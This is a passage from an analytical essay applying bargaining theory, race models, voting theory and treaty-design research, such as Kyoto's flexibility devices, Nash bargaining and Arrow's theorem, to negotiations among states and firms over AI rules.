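Besides being unsure about their own future, the parties may be unsure about each other, which usually makes agreement harder. *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) separates uncertainty about the state of the world from uncertainty about other parties' preferences and behaviour. A state that cannot see what its rival is doing fears that the rival is cheating. If it does not know the rival's preferences, it fears that the rival wants to cheat.

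Even a small doubt about whether a rival will comply can change which rule a developer prefers. In the earlier example, both developers estimate their chances at 0.5 and prefer B by 5.5 to 5. Suppose that B would be worth only 2 to a developer if its rival secretly broke the rule, and that rule A contains nothing to break. A developer would then prefer A if it thought there was more than a one-in-seven chance that its rival would cheat.

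The fear can block cooperation even if it is mistaken, as happens in assurance problems. Hasenclever and colleagues cite the US-Soviet arrangements for preventing accidental war. Neither superpower could easily see what the other was doing, so they needed a regime to reassure them.

### Racing to the Precipice

Uncertainty about a rival's capabilities has a less obvious effect. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

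A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters in the race. Capability mostly decides the winner when µ is large, but a team can greatly improve its chances by neglecting safety when µ is small.

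Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows any capability, even its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, lowering its safety only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and the teams choose complete safety if this formula gives 1 or more.

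If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level it is not worthwhile for the runner-up to compete by cutting its own precautions.

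For two teams, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Setting | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| *e* = 1/2, µ = 1/2 | 1/2 | 7/9 | 2/3 |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both settings. Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that the danger grows the more the teams know about each other, but they later note that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low, as in the bottom row.

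Their other results are mostly what one would expect. Less enmity always reduces the risk, and so does a higher µ. Adding teams usually increases the risk, except when teams know only their own capabilities and µ is fairly high. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team that neglected safety.

The teams in this model never negotiate, but judging by their payoffs, they have most reason to agree before they know who is ahead. In the top row, if all capabilities will become public before the teams choose their safety levels, each team initially expects a payoff of 7/24 from the race. If both could bind themselves to complete safety, each would expect 12/24, so both would sign. Once they learn who is ahead, only the leader gains from the agreement, because the runner-up gets 0 either way. The leader would then have to offer the runner-up something in return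 for its consent. With less enmity, the runner-up would also benefit from the leader's precautions, but both teams together would still have most reason to agree before learning their positions.

The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) assume instead that luck also matters, so a better score only raises a state's chance of winning. States in this model compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but cut their precautions to get ahead when they discover they are close. Overall, public information about capabilities is less risky than private information, unless small leads are nearly decisive. Their historical example is the atomic bomb, which the American government pursued without knowing how far Germany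 had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can damage trust and make agreements harder to reach. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a version of this problem in which two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady, slower speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this risk by "pacing", or holding their capabilities level with safety research, and each can deter the other from speeding up by threatening to race in response.

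The threat is weaker if each firm can see only the models that its rival has deployed. A firm can then race secretly and build up a lead before its rival notices, and the lead is larger if the delay between development and deployment is longer. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, and β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's. If the risk of disaster is constant once capability is ahead of safety, the firms cannot sustain pacing when that risk is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and they can sustain it despite any delay when the risk is at least (1 − *g*)α. Between these limits, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. For *g* = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

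The two models lead to different conclusions about openness because they describe different situations. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and cannot respond to one another afterwards, so what they learn can only affect how hard they compete. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep watching each other, so they can use the same kind of information to enforce an understanding. The second situation is probably closer to the one facing anyone who wants a lasting agreement on AI.

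### Rules that leave room for change

Parties who worry that a rule will turn out badly can make it easier to change or to leave. Four devices are common:

- An expiry date ends a rule, or the specific targets in it, unless the parties renew them.
- A review clause commits the parties to reconsider the rule at set times or in the light of new evidence.
- An escape clause lets one party suspend an obligation in unusual circumstances while the rule stays in force.
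- A framework treaty sets out aims and procedures, and the parties add binding limits later in separate agreements called protocols.

Koremenos and colleagues proposed conjectures about why international institutions differ in such features and asked contributors to assess them in eight case studies. One was that institutions are more flexible when the state of the world is more uncertain, and all five studies that examined it supported it. In the studies of trade agreements, civil aviation and European payments after the Second World War, flexible provisions let governments respond to economic shocks without dismantling the institution.

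Flexibility also has drawbacks. Two of the contributors, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach, pointed out that states will prefer strict rules when each side's benefit depends on the other side following the exact terms. A limit on training AI models might be like this. If a state accepts the limit only because its rival does, an escape clause for the rival could remove the first state's reason to sign.

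Koremenos and colleagues asked the project's contributors to concentrate on the conjectures most relevant to their cases, which may have made the results look better than they would in a random sample. They also treated uncertainty as a known list of possible outcomes, each with a probability. They accepted the political scientist Alexander Wendt's objection that this leaves out the truly unknown. The objection matters for AI because negotiators can hardly list everything that future models might do.

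Thompson (2010), in *Rational design in motion*, raised a different objection. Almost every international problem involves some uncertainty and almost every treaty contains some flexibility, so finding them together does not show that one caused the other. He therefore studied what governments said and did during the climate negotiations, using meeting records, official documents and interviews with participants.

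The climate regime began with a 1992 framework treaty that asked industrialised countries to take the lead in cutting emissions but set no binding limits. In 1995 the parties agreed to negotiate such limits, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut emissions to an average of 5.2 per cent below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. Governments did not know how severe warming would be, where it would do most damage, or what it would cost to prevent, so they used several of the devices listed above. A country could withdraw with one year's notice. Targets applied to five-year periods, after which the parties would negotiate new ones. Every delegation's proposal had called for reviews, and these would take account of new science.

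Kyoto also let countries choose how to meet their targets. They could cut emissions at home, plant forests that absorb carbon dioxide, pay for projects abroad, or buy emission credits from other countries. Thompson calls this "means flexibility", because a country can change its methods without changing its target. He concludes that, up to 1997, governments wanted flexibility largely because they were uncertain. But some also used uncertainty as a tactic. Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for more studies before negotiations began, and the small island states replied that uncertainty did not justify endless information gathering.

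After Kyoto, countries' motives changed as new studies gave a clearer picture of what the targets would cost. Costs differed widely, and the United States, Canada and Japan, which faced higher costs than most of Europe, pressed for looser rules on forests and credits. The protocol could take effect only if it covered 55 per cent of the industrialised countries' emissions, so when the United States withdrew in 2001, the remaining large emitters could demand concessions. Russia threatened not to ratify and nearly doubled the credit it could claim for managing its forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. By the end of 2001, the concessions on forests and farmland had reduced the average cut in emissions from 5.2 to about 2 per cent.

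These events fit the idea of a veil. Governments accepted demanding targets while the costs were unclear, then fought over who would bear them as they became clearer. But the American withdrawal changed the parties' bargaining power at about the same time, so the case does not show how much of the change came from better knowledge of the costs. Thompson concludes that parties who all face the same uncertainty have reason to make the whole agreement renegotiable. If the uncertainty affects some more than others, they have reason to let individual members adjust while the agreement stays in place.

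Brennan and Buchanan's argument implies that making a rule more flexible can weaken the veil of uncertainty. Suppose today's leading developer thinks it has a 0.9 chance of leading next year, but an average chance of only 0.5 over the next ten years. If the rule will last one year, the developer values rule A at 9 and rule B at 5.9, so it insists on A. If the rule will last ten years, the developer values A at 5 a year and B at 5.5, so it accepts B. An expiry date protects the parties against a rule that turns out badly, but it also means they only have to consider the near future, which they can foresee better. Review clauses avoid some of this problem if changing the rule still requires everyone's consent, because the leader then cannot count on getting better terms at the first review.

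### How much can today's AI leaders foresee?

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers knew what resources they had, but almost nothing about how hard it would be to build powerful AI or which approach would work. Today a company that sells frontier AI knows its computing capacity, its customers and its unreleased models, and can estimate fairly well what a licence or a limit on training would cost it next year. It therefore has little uncertainty about how short-term rules of this kind would affect it. Fudenberg and Koh report that critics of a government-led slowdown already expect it to protect established firms. Even if these critics are wrong, people who think they know who will benefit from a rule will not judge it as if they might end up on either side.

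The veil of uncertainty is thicker for rules whose effects depend on events that no developer can predict. A duty to report serious accidents, or a fund to pay for them, resembles Buchanan's example of liability, because any of the leading developers might have the next accident. This holds only among the developers, because the public is much more likely to suffer an AI accident than to cause one, and its representatives therefore know whether a rule would favor the public.

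Uncertainty about who will win the race may also restrain the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models competition between countries to build superintelligent AI. It suggests that knowing what such a system requires might encourage a confident frontrunner to race, whereas if the requirements are uncertain, neither side can be sure of winning. But a leader can be unsure of winning and still be confident enough to refuse to share, as the example of the two developers showed. A clear ranking doesn't necessarily calm the follower either. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development.

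Even so, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. This does not show that these executives are behind a veil, because in Fudenberg and Koh's basic model the leading firm may wait for the follower even when both can see who is ahead, since a disaster would ruin them both. Rules about sharing the gains from AI would be a better test. If the veil matters, companies should accept such rules more readily while the lead is still changing hands than after one of them has secured it.

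## Which rule do bargainers or voters choose?

Several rules may be acceptable to all parties. In the audit example, a state and a firm both preferred any of three rules to no agreement, but ranked the three in opposite order. Economists study how parties choose among such rules using bargaining theory when everyone must consent and social choice theory when the group votes.

### The Nash bargaining solution

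Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people who are equally good at bargaining and know each other's preferences completely. He wanted to work out how much each should expect to gain. Suppose an agreement gives them payoffs *x*₁ and *x*₂, and their disagreement payoffs are *d*₁ and *d*₂. Nash's answer, now called the Nash bargaining solution, is the agreement that maximises

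(*x*₁ − *d*₁) × (*x*₂ − *d*₂),

the product of their gains. Only agreements that leave neither party worse off than no agreement count.

Multiplying the gains favours the party that gains least. Raising a gain from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising a gain from 7 to 8 increases it by only a seventh. The solution therefore tends not to be a lopsided deal, though the gains need not be equal.

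| Rule | Product if both disagreement payoffs are 0 | Product if the state's rises to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor chosen by the firm | 3 × 9 = 27 | The state refuses |
| Jointly approved auditor | 6 × 7 = 42 | 1 × 7 = 7 |
| Government licence | 9 × 2 = 18 | 4 × 2 = 8 |

Joint approval wins at first. If the state then acquires its own means of testing the firm's models, its disagreement payoff rises to 5. It will no longer accept an auditor chosen by the firm, which is worth only 3 to it. The licence now beats joint approval by 8 to 7, although both parties would still accept joint approval. A better alternative to agreement can therefore change which acceptable rule the parties choose, even if they never use that alternative.

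Nash did not simply assume that people multiply their gains. He started from four conditions, or axioms, and proved that only this formula satisfies them all:

- Pareto optimality: the agreement is always on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the parties are in interchangeable positions, they get equal payoffs.
- Scale invariance: the agreement does not depend on the units or the zero point used to measure each party's payoffs.
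- Contraction independence: if options that the parties did not choose become unavailable, they still choose the same agreement.

The proof also assumes that the set of possible payoffs is convex, which means that the parties can mix any two agreements. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who toss a coin to decide between the park and the cinema. Each values the coin toss at the average of what the two outings are worth to them.

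The argument starts by rescaling the payoffs so that disagreement gives each party 0 and the agreement with the largest product gives each party 1. No available agreement can then give the parties a total above 2, because mixing it with the (1, 1) agreement would produce a product above 1. The next step is to add imaginary options until the set is symmetric, still with no total above 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality require the parties to choose (1, 1) from this larger set. Contraction independence then requires them to choose it from the original set too.

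*Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) shows that Nash's formula still follows if we replace the efficiency axiom with a requirement that each party gain from the agreement.

The theory assumes a convex set of options, which the table simplifies to three audit rules. With only three, a small change in payoffs can move the parties from one rule to a very different one. If the state and the firm could mix the rules, they would still choose joint approval when both disagreement payoffs are 0. When the state's disagreement payoff is 5, they would choose the licence with probability 8/15 and joint approval otherwise. The state would get 7.6 on average and the firm about 4.3, less extreme than the 9 and 2 under the licence alone. Governments rarely choose rules at random, but they could license about half of a firm's models and send jointly approved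 auditors to the rest.

Attitudes to risk also affect the outcome. In another of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a country that wants to join it bargain over the tariff *t*, from 0 to 1, that the country may charge on European goods. The Union's payoff is 1 − *t* and the country's is *t*, so the Nash solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the country is more cautious and its payoff is √*t*, the solution falls to 1/3. Caution helped the two AI developers in the previous section agree on sharing, but in a bargain over terms, the more cautious side gets a worse deal.

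Analysts can easily relax Nash's assumption of equal bargaining skill by giving each party's gain an exponent that represents its bargaining strength, with the two exponents adding up to 1. In the original audit table, the formula selects the licence if the state's exponent is above about 0.76, and the firm's own auditor if it is below about 0.27. This makes the formula more flexible but less informative, because an analyst who picks the exponents after seeing the result can account for any of the three rules.

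### Two other ways to divide the gains

Contraction independence is the most controversial of the axioms. William Thomson (2022) recalls in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash himself later had misgivings about it. Critics objected that losing an option may weaken one party's position more than the other's, even if nobody expected to choose that option.

Suppose a court decides that the state has no power to license AI models. The Nash solution is still joint approval. But licensing was the state's favourite rule and the firm's least favourite, so one might expect the firm to demand more without that option on the table.

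Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, offered a solution that reflects such changes. It depends on each party's aspiration payoff, the most it could get from any agreement that the other side would accept. The parties choose the efficient agreement that gives each the same fraction of its greatest possible gain. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the aspiration payoffs, this means

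(*x*₁ − *d*₁) / (*a*₁ − *d*₁) = (*x*₂ − *d*₂) / (*a*₂ − *d*₂).

The court's ruling lowers the state's aspiration payoff from 9 to 6. If the parties can mix rules, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the firm about a 31 per cent chance of choosing its own auditor, up from zero before the ruling. The solution keeps Nash's other three axioms but replaces contraction independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that new options not hurt a party if they leave the other side's aspiration payoff unchanged.

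Kalai also developed the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties the largest equal gain available, so that *x*₁ − *d*₁ = *x*₂ − *d*₂. It is attractive for integrative bargaining because, as Kıbrıs explains, no party loses under it when the set of possible agreements grows. A firm that thought of a new kind of audit would not need to hide the idea for fear of ending up worse off. Neither of the other solutions guarantees this.

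The drawback is that equal gains are meaningful only if the two parties' points are comparable. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes a basic division in the theory between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which treat payoffs as numbers that only record each party's own preferences, and the egalitarian solution, which treats them as real amounts, such as willingness to pay. Multiplying all the firm's payoffs in the audit table by four would switch the egalitarian choice among the three rules from joint approval to the licence, even though nobody's preferences had changed. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky choices would stay the same.

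All three solutions select joint approval from the short menu when the state's disagreement payoff is 0 and the licence when it is 5. Their selections differ once the parties can mix the two rules.

| Solution | Probability of the licence when the state's disagreement payoff is 0 | Probability when it is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0 | 53% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 12.5% | 47% |
| Egalitarian | 12.5% | 75% |

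Joint approval has the remaining probability in each case. All three solutions move towards the licence as the state's alternative improves, so the choice among their axioms affects how far the solution moves but not in which direction.

### Why patience is power

None of these solutions describes the negotiation itself. Rubinstein (1982) does so in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, using a simple model in which two parties take turns proposing how to divide a fixed benefit. The other party either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal in the next round. Both parties lose from delay because each values a benefit received one round later at only a fraction of what it would be worth now. This fraction, called the discount factor, is higher for a more patient party.

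Suppose a firm with discount factor δ₁ makes the first offer to a state with discount factor δ₂. Let *x* be the share that the firm gets when it proposes and *y* the share that the state gets when it proposes. The firm need only offer the state as much as the state would get by waiting a round, so 1 − *x* = δ₂*y*. By the same reasoning, the state will offer 1 − *y* = δ₁*x* when its turn comes. Solving the two equations gives

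*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂).

If both discount factors are 0.9, the firm gets about 53 per cent, more than half because it makes the first offer. If the state's factor is only 0.8, the firm gets 71 per cent, or 64 per cent if the state makes the first offer. The parties agree in the first round in every case, since both can foresee what would happen if they waited.

Rubinstein also considered parties that pay a fixed cost for each round instead of discounting the future. The split is then much more one-sided. If the first proposer has the lower cost, it takes everything. If it has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost for one round.

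Muthoo (2000) points out in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* that parties can prepare to wait longer for a deal. A union may save for a strike fund, and a firm may stockpile goods. Margaret Thatcher's government had the British Coal Board build up a year's supply of coal before its confrontation with the miners. Poorer countries usually cannot prepare like this, which is one reason Muthoo expects them to get worse terms in trade talks.

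In a negotiation over AI audits, each side's patience depends partly on which rules apply during the talks. A firm that can keep releasing models loses little from delay, while a government that fears an accident may lose a lot. If the law forbids releases until the two sides agree on an auditor, the firm is likely to be in more of a hurry. The choice of temporary rules may therefore settle much of the dispute over permanent ones.

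Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this game to Nash's formula. They studied one version in which the parties settle because they dislike delay and another in which they settle because the talks might collapse. As these pressures become very small, the outcome of each version approaches a Nash bargaining solution, provided the analyst chooses the right disagreement payoffs. Muthoo's distinction between inside and outside options shows why that choice needs care. A homeowner's inside option is the benefit of living in the house while she haggles with a buyer, and her outside option is a firm offer from someone else. Similarly, a state's position while audit talks continue may differ considerably from its position after they fail.

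The risk that talks collapse also gives the party with more to lose a reason to compromise. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, this pushes the parties towards an equal split, because a party with a larger share of the benefit loses more if the talks break down.

The neat predictions depend on what the parties can do while they disagree. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) have the parties play a separate game in each round that ends without an agreement, so each can affect the other's payoff during the talks. If the parties are patient enough, there may then be many equilibria, some of which involve delay even though both sides are rational and fully informed. Negotiations over AI rules seem closer to this version, because firms keep releasing models and governments keep legislating while they talk.

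### What bargainers do in experiments

Usher (2008), in *Mysterious Bargaining*, doubts that we can use any of these models to predict which bargain people will strike. The models rely on a shared sense of fairness or on a fixed procedure for making offers, and he considers both too far from real negotiations. He argues that people do reach bargains, but that our confidence that they will comes from experience rather than theorems.

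Laboratory evidence gives this view some support. In *'Solving' the Bargaining Problem*, Schellenberg (1990) compared the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and a solution by Dan Felsenthal and Abraham Diskin in experiments with pairs of student volunteers. The Felsenthal-Diskin solution measures each party's gains from its worst efficient agreement instead of from no agreement. In the original audit table, those starting points would be 3 for the state and 2 for the firm.

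The students sat on opposite sides of a screen and played a game in which each had two choices. No combination of choices gave both players a gain, so both could benefit only by taking turns or compensating each other. In the first experiment, pairs could discuss their plans before each set of ten rounds. Most pairs found a consistent way to share the gains, but the method varied from pair to pair, and no formal solution reliably predicted it.

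In the second experiment, each pair played under several conditions, including a single round for up to ten cents in which the players could pay each other part of the winnings. In that round, most pairs split the gain exactly in half, as Felsenthal and Diskin's solution predicted. But an equal split is also the most obvious choice, so Schellenberg ran a third experiment with the same outcomes rearranged to change what would happen without an agreement. The students paid little attention to that starting point and looked instead at the available gains and how to share them fairly.

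Schellenberg concluded that three considerations described the agreements better than any of the formulas. People wanted a solution that was prominent (easy to think of and carry out), efficient, and equitable, which in these experiments mostly meant equal. When no solution had all three qualities, some pairs gave up one, but every stable agreement had at least two.

This description resembles Oran Young's conditions for institutional bargaining, which include a salient solution and an option that everyone considers equitable. It is also much vaguer than Nash's formula. In the audit example, joint approval is simple, efficient and fairly even, so it fits both Schellenberg's description and Nash's formula. If the state's alternative improves, however, Nash's formula selects the licence, while bargainers like Schellenberg's students might stay with joint approval because it still looks fair.

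Students playing for a few cents ignored their alternatives, but that is not enough reason to expect governments to do the same. A ministry with a draft law ready knows what it can do without the firm's consent. Schellenberg allows that in more complex cases people may base fairness on past contributions or existing status instead of strict equality. Earlier tests of Nash's solution had also given mixed results. The formula is probably more useful for predicting the direction in which a change in alternatives will push an agreement than for predicting the exact terms.

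### When a majority decides

Many institutions do not require everyone's consent. Even when a majority can decide, there may be no rule that most members prefer. Suppose three states must choose among three regimes for frontier AI: reporting by developers, inspection by foreign experts, and licensing by each state's own agency.

| State | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
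| A | Licensing | Inspection | Reporting |
| B | Inspection | Reporting | Licensing |
| C | Reporting | Licensing | Inspection |

State A has no large developers and wants strict rules. State B wants to see what its rivals are doing but does not want to delay its own companies. State C prefers light rules, but if it must accept strict ones, it would rather license models itself than admit foreign inspectors.

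Licensing beats inspection with the votes of A and C, inspection beats reporting with the votes of A and B, and reporting beats licensing with the votes of B and C. These results form a majority cycle, even though each state ranks the regimes consistently. Whichever regime the states adopt, two of them would vote to replace it with another.

The order of votes then decides the result. If the states first choose between licensing and inspection, licensing wins and then loses to reporting. If they start with inspection and reporting, licensing wins the final vote, and if they start with reporting and licensing, inspection does. A chair who sets the agenda can obtain any of the three by saving it for the last vote.

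This assumes that the states vote for what they prefer at each step. If they look ahead, the chair needs a different plan. In the first sequence, state A can see that licensing will lose to reporting in the final vote, so it votes for inspection in the first. Inspection wins that vote and then beats reporting, which would have won if the states had not looked ahead. The order of votes still determines which rule wins.

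Cycles are especially common when members are dividing something. Usher notes that under majority rule, any division of a pie can lose to some other division. Suppose three states share $12 billion of computing equipment. An equal split of (4, 4, 4) loses to (6, 6, 0), which loses to (0, 7, 5), which loses to (3, 0, 9). The first two states then prefer to go back to (4, 4, 4). Members can always form a new majority by offering a little more to someone the last deal left out.

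### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't imply

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether some other way of combining rankings could avoid this problem. He set four conditions:

- The method must produce a consistent group ranking from any set of individual rankings.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group must do so too.
- How the group ranks two options must depend only on how its members rank those two.
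- No member may be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no method can meet all four conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails the first condition because it can produce cycles. Giving each option points for its place in each member's ranking avoids cycles but fails the third condition, because the group's order of two options can reverse when members change their minds only about another option.

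The third condition is sometimes called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name many economists also use for Nash's contraction independence. Nash's axiom concerns what happens to an agreement when unchosen options disappear, whereas Arrow's condition concerns the information a group uses to rank a pair of options.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but many sets cause no trouble, so groups can still make consistent decisions without a dictator. Suppose the three regimes, from lightest to strictest, are reporting, inspection and licensing. If each state has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it, majority rule produces no cycle, and the middle state's favourite wins. The cycle above arose because state C preferred both extremes to inspection. If C came to trust foreign inspectors enough to prefer inspection to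 its own licensing system, inspection would beat both alternatives.

The theorem also doesn't show that all voting methods are equally bad, since they fail different conditions and some fail them more often than others. It covers only methods that use rankings. The Nash bargaining solution uses more information, including how strongly each party prefers one option to another and what each would get without an agreement. Negotiators can learn some of this by offering trades, which is one reason a group stuck in a cycle may do better to bargain than to keep voting.

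### What unanimity protects

Unanimity avoids cycles in a different way. Any member who prefers the existing arrangement can refuse a change, so no group can impose a loss on that member. Kıbrıs points out that this makes the choice uneven, because an agreement needs everyone's consent but any one party can cause disagreement alone.

The same veto protects whatever arrangement already exists, fair or not. Suppose the firm in the audit example already chooses its own auditor. Joint approval would leave the firm worse off, so it would block the change unless the state offered something in return, such as faster permits for data centres. If joint approval were already the rule, the state could also stop the firm from going back to choosing its own auditor.

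Unanimity also does not determine which improvement the parties will choose. If they start with no audit rule, they would all prefer any of the three to having none. Once they adopt one, neither of the others can replace it without compensation, because all three are on the Pareto frontier. The party that gets its favourite proposal considered first may therefore have a lasting advantage, much like the chair in the majority vote.

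### How many votes should a decision need?

A group can require any number of votes for a decision, from one member's to everyone's. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock compared the external costs and decision costs of these rules. External costs are the losses a member expects from decisions that others make against its wishes. They fall as the required number of votes rises, and disappear under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement. They rise steeply as the rule nears unanimity, because the last few members gain the power to hold out.

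An invented example with five parties shows how the two costs combine.

| Votes required | External costs | Decision costs | Total | Total if external costs double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The total is lowest at three votes, a simple majority. If the external costs double, the best threshold rises to four. Unanimity has the lowest total only if the external costs are more than five times those in the first column.

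This reasoning favours different thresholds for different decisions. A body that oversees AI testing might update technical standards by majority vote, because a mistake is easy to correct and delay could leave the standards out of date. Its members would probably want a higher threshold for giving inspectors access to secret models, since a bad decision could do members lasting harm.

The calculation is simplest when every party expects the same costs. But a state with several leading developers may expect to lose more from majority decisions than a state with none, and so want a higher voting threshold. The parties then need a rule for choosing the voting rule, and they could disagree about that too. Buchanan and Tullock recognised this regress but concentrated on the role of unanimous consent.

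### Voting rules that survive a vote

Barberà and Jackson (2004) approached the regress in *Choosing How to Choose* by asking which voting rules would last. They call a rule self-stable if members voting under it would not replace it with any other rule.

In their model, a group will later choose between the status quo and a change, which needs at least *s* votes to pass. The members choose *s* before they know which side they will be on, though each knows every member's probability of favouring the change. The model depends on this partial veil of uncertainty. If the members already knew their positions, a vote on *s* would make no difference, since any side with enough votes to lower the threshold could already pass the change.

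If all members have the same probability of favouring change, and their number is odd, simple majority is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if they are all very unlikely to want change. Suppose each of five members has only a 1 per cent chance of wanting a change. If three of them want it, each member is more likely to be one of those three than one of the other two, so each wants three votes to be enough.

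When members differ, there may be no self-stable rule. Barberà and Jackson give an example with five voters. Three have a 1/2 chance of wanting change, and the other two have chances of 3/8 and 3/16. The first three prefer a threshold of two votes, the fourth prefers three, and the fifth prefers four. If the threshold is four, the first four voters can lower it to three. If it is three, the first three voters can lower it to two. But if it is two, the last two voters have enough votes to raise it back to three. Thresholds of one and five don't last either, because everyone wants to move away from them.

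A group can avoid this by using a separate rule for amendments. Making ordinary decisions by majority but requiring unanimity to change the voting rule is always self-stable. At least one member always wants a threshold no lower than a majority, and at least one wants a threshold no higher, so someone will veto any proposed change. A less demanding amendment rule may fail. In one of their examples, 11 of 16 members want to lower the threshold below a majority, which is enough votes to change it even if amendments require two-thirds.

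California had the opposite arrangement, requiring a smaller majority to change the voting rule than to pass a decision under it. Local school bonds needed a two-thirds vote, but a simple majority of the state's voters could change that requirement. In 2000 they lowered it to 55 per cent, with only 53.4 per cent voting in favour.

Barberà and Jackson stress that a self-stable rule is not necessarily a good one. Their model gives every member one vote and assumes that each cares equally about winning, whichever side it is on. Members of an AI regime would differ in both respects. A state with most of the world's advanced computing capacity, for example, might refuse to join on equal terms. The model is still a reason to write the amendment rule as carefully as the rest of the agreement. If members can change the voting threshold as easily as they update a list of tests, those who lose a vote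 on the tests may try to change the threshold next.

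## Why do parties reject rules that could benefit them all?

States and firms often keep arrangements that leave all of them worse off than they could be, although Nash's theory assumes that bargainers end up on the Pareto frontier. This can happen even when everyone understands the benefits of a better arrangement, because a party that gains from a new rule may still lose bargaining power in later negotiations.

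### When one deal changes the next

In Busch and Muthoo's two-issue model, agreement on the first issue, X, would be worth *mX* a year to the two parties together, and agreement on the second, Y, would be worth *mY*. If either party refuses to begin, both keep what they have now. Busch and Muthoo call these disagreement payoffs on each issue "inside options"; let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be each party's total over both issues. The status quo is wasteful, so *d*₁ + *d*₂ is less than *mX* + *mY*.

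To see who would refuse, start from the end. Suppose a deal on X gives party 1 a share *x*. It also changes what each party would get on Y if the talks on Y failed, to *f*₁ and *f*₂. Under the Nash bargaining solution, each party then gets its new disagreement payoff on Y plus half of whatever remains, so party 1 ends up with

*x* + *f*₁ + ½(*mY* − *f*₁ − *f*₂) = *x* + *mY*/2 + (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/2.

If the deal on X makes the parties equally strong, *f*₁ equals *f*₂ and the last term disappears. Party 1 can get at most the whole of X, so the best total it can hope for is *mX* + *mY*/2. It therefore refuses to negotiate if

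*d*₁ > *mX* + *mY*/2.

The same condition applies to party 2, but at most one party can meet it. If both did, their disagreement payoffs would add up to more than the two agreements are worth.

Suppose *mX* is 4, *mY* is 12, and the parties now get 11 and 3.

| Situation | Party 1 | Party 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| Best deal for party 1 if *mX* = 4 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
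| Best deal for party 1 if *mX* = 6 | 12 | 6 | 18 |

With *mX* at 4, party 1 refuses because it would lose 1 a year even if party 2 gave up everything on X. Party 2 would still double its payoff after that concession. The deal would go ahead with any *mX* above 5. At 6, for example, party 1 can get as much as 12.

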